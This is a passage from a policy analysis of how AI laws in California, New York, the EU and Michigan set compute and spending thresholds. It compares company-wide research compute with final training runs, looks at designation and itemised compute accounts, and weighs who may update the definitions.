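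Three months earlier, the Institute for Law & AI had instead preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds for the time being. It thought a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk or benefit at issue. It conceded that compute thresholds will become obsolete and that regulators need to be able to update them quickly.

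Research spending does poorly on clarity because the total depends on which costs are counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers any activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models with the express or foreseeable aim of roughly human-level reasoning. A company that uses the same chips for customers during the day and experiments at night would have to divide their cost, and would need a rule for staff who work on both. These accounting problems are familiar and probably easier than tracing a model's ancestry.

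A company-based trigger works better for the largest developers than for efficient smaller ones. It would cover a company like Anthropic even if most of its models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. But it would miss a small company that reached the frontier cheaply, which might be the company regulators knew least about. Covering any developer that meets either a spending test or a model test would reduce this problem, although developers would then have to apply both tests.

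Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed approach in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. California's law already works partly this way, although most of its duties still concern only frontier models.

### How much more a company-wide count includes

A company's research compute is much larger than the compute in its released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI compared the two for three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figures for OpenAI are earlier estimates by Epoch AI. The last two columns follow from the first two:

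| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The final-run figures include post-training and cover all the models each company released in a matching period, so the gap between a company's total and its largest single model is even wider. Denain and Wu count a base model only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

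The estimates are rough. One family of video models, Hailuo, accounts for much of MiniMax's share, and leaving it out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%. The figures also measure spending instead of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller. If OpenAI's other research got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, its total would be 5.7 times its final runs in operations, compared with 10.4 times in dollars.

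Even so, a legislature could not simply apply the same threshold to the whole company. Suppose a developer's released models used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and all its research and training used 5.7 times as much, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would exceed a company-wide threshold of 10^26 even though none of its models came near that figure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample line of $1 billion and Michigan's line of $100 million are closer than they look, if Michigan counts only final runs. A company that spends $1 billion on research compute and divides it as OpenAI did in 2024 spends about $96 million on final runs. Salaries and other research costs would bring a company to $1 billion sooner. MiniMax spent about a seventh of $1 billion on research compute, and Z.ai spent about a fifth.

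### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

The EU AI Act keeps a threshold for each model but lets the Commission correct the result in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

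Designation is most useful for models whose compute understates their abilities, such as a distilled student model at 7 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the most advanced models. It is less useful for two firms that cross the threshold together, or for a team of models that is dangerous only in combination, because the duties have to apply to one provider and one model.

Rebuttal helps in the opposite case, such as when a merged model exceeds the threshold but is hardly better than the models it combines. Both procedures replace a dispute about counting with one about capability, which is closer to what the law is meant to address. But the result depends on which benchmarks the parties use and which models count as the most advanced at the time.

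The compute count still determines who bears the burden of proof. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must persuade the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime. Below that figure, those duties apply only once the Commission has justified designating the model. Whether a model's total is 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 therefore matters less than it would in California, but it can still determine whether anyone assesses the model's risks before release.

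California and New York have no comparable procedures. A Californian regulator can't extend the law to a dangerous model that used 9 × 10^25 operations, and a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^26 can't get an exemption by showing that the model is weak.

### Itemised compute accounts

Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, explaining their estimates and justifying anything they left out. They compare it with the financial records that companies already file. For the family tree at the beginning, with one base model, two variants and a merge, such an account might look like this:

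| Activity | FLOP | Starting weights | Contributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base | 8 × 10^25 | Random | Chat, coding and merged models |
| Reinforcement learning for chat | 1 × 10^25 | Base | Chat and merged models |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 1.5 × 10^25 | Base | Coding and merged models |
| Training the small model | 3 × 10^25 | Random | Small model |
| Video model and failed experiments | 6 × 10^25 | Various | Video model or no product |

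The layout, including the column for starting weights, is illustrative and not part of their proposal. A regulator could use it to calculate a total for any unit. The largest row is the largest single run, the first three rows total 1.05 × 10^26 for the merged model, the first four total 1.35 × 10^26 for the brand-name family, and all five total 1.95 × 10^26 for the developer. If the law later changed its definition of a model, the developer could reuse the same records.

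An account doesn't determine which total is the legal one or who must keep the account. If only developers above the threshold must keep one, a developer that wrongly places itself below the threshold produces no account for anyone to check. A lower threshold for record-keeping, perhaps a tenth of the main one, would help. This duty could be much less burdensome than the main duties, because developers would only have to keep the records and provide them on request.

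Casper and colleagues would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duties. If the law used only one measure, a developer could reduce that one. For example, training data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but can use a lot. Cost is also easier to establish when a developer buys access to another company's model, because the bill is exact even if only that company knows how much compute the answers took. Basic research that later helps several models is difficult to assign to one project, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable.

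### Updating the definitions

All of these numbers and definitions will need revision, so it matters who can change them. California's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with a federal definition if one exists and suits the state law's purposes. The Center for Data Innovation reports that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would create a federal definition.

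The department can only recommend changes, but an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made in response to opponents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no report filed as of August 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 in response to the first report would take effect in January 2028. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's median forecast, the largest training run would be more than four times as large by then.

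Rulemaking in New York might settle how to count disputed compute, but it can't replace the 10^26 figure that the legislature wrote into the definition. From 2028, the state's annual report on the act may recommend changes. The EU can change its threshold faster because the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

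### A broad principle or a list of rules

Legislators must also choose how to describe the compute that counts. The Commission's guidelines start from the broad principle that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities, while California's law lists kinds of training to include.

A principle is harder to evade than a list. Suppose a developer uses 9.4 × 10^25 operations on ordinary training and another 10^25 on a new technique that improves the model but isn't clearly training or a modification. Under the principle, both count, and the total is 1.04 × 10^26. If the law uses a list instead, the developer can argue that the technique isn't on it and report only 9.4 × 10^25. The legislature would then have to add the technique by name, and developers might have moved to another one by then.

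A list of what counts is easier to apply than a general principle. An engineer can look up whether fine-tuning counts, but may not be able to tell whether a failed experiment that helped the team avoid a mistake "contributed" to a model. Under the principle, two honest developers could do the same work and report different totals. The principle is also harder to use before training begins, when a developer doesn't yet know which branches it will discard. A list also better fits the criteria for California's yearly review, which include simplicity and early decisions.

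Erben and colleagues recommend combining the two in a default rule that counts all compute that directly updates the weights unless a specific exclusion applies. The developer, who knows most about a new technique, then has to make the case for excluding it, and regulators have only a short list of exclusions to maintain. The rule works best if an agency can revise that list without a new statute, as the Commission can with its guidelines.

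Uncertainty is also easier to accept when the duty is to keep records or publish a report than when a wrong total could lead to a large fine. A law could use the broad principle to decide who must keep records and a narrower list to decide who faces penalties. Company-based laws would need to make the same choice about spending. Michigan's bill, for example, doesn't specify whether the $100 million includes failed runs and synthetic data. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, whether they count could change a developer's total by up to a factor of ten.
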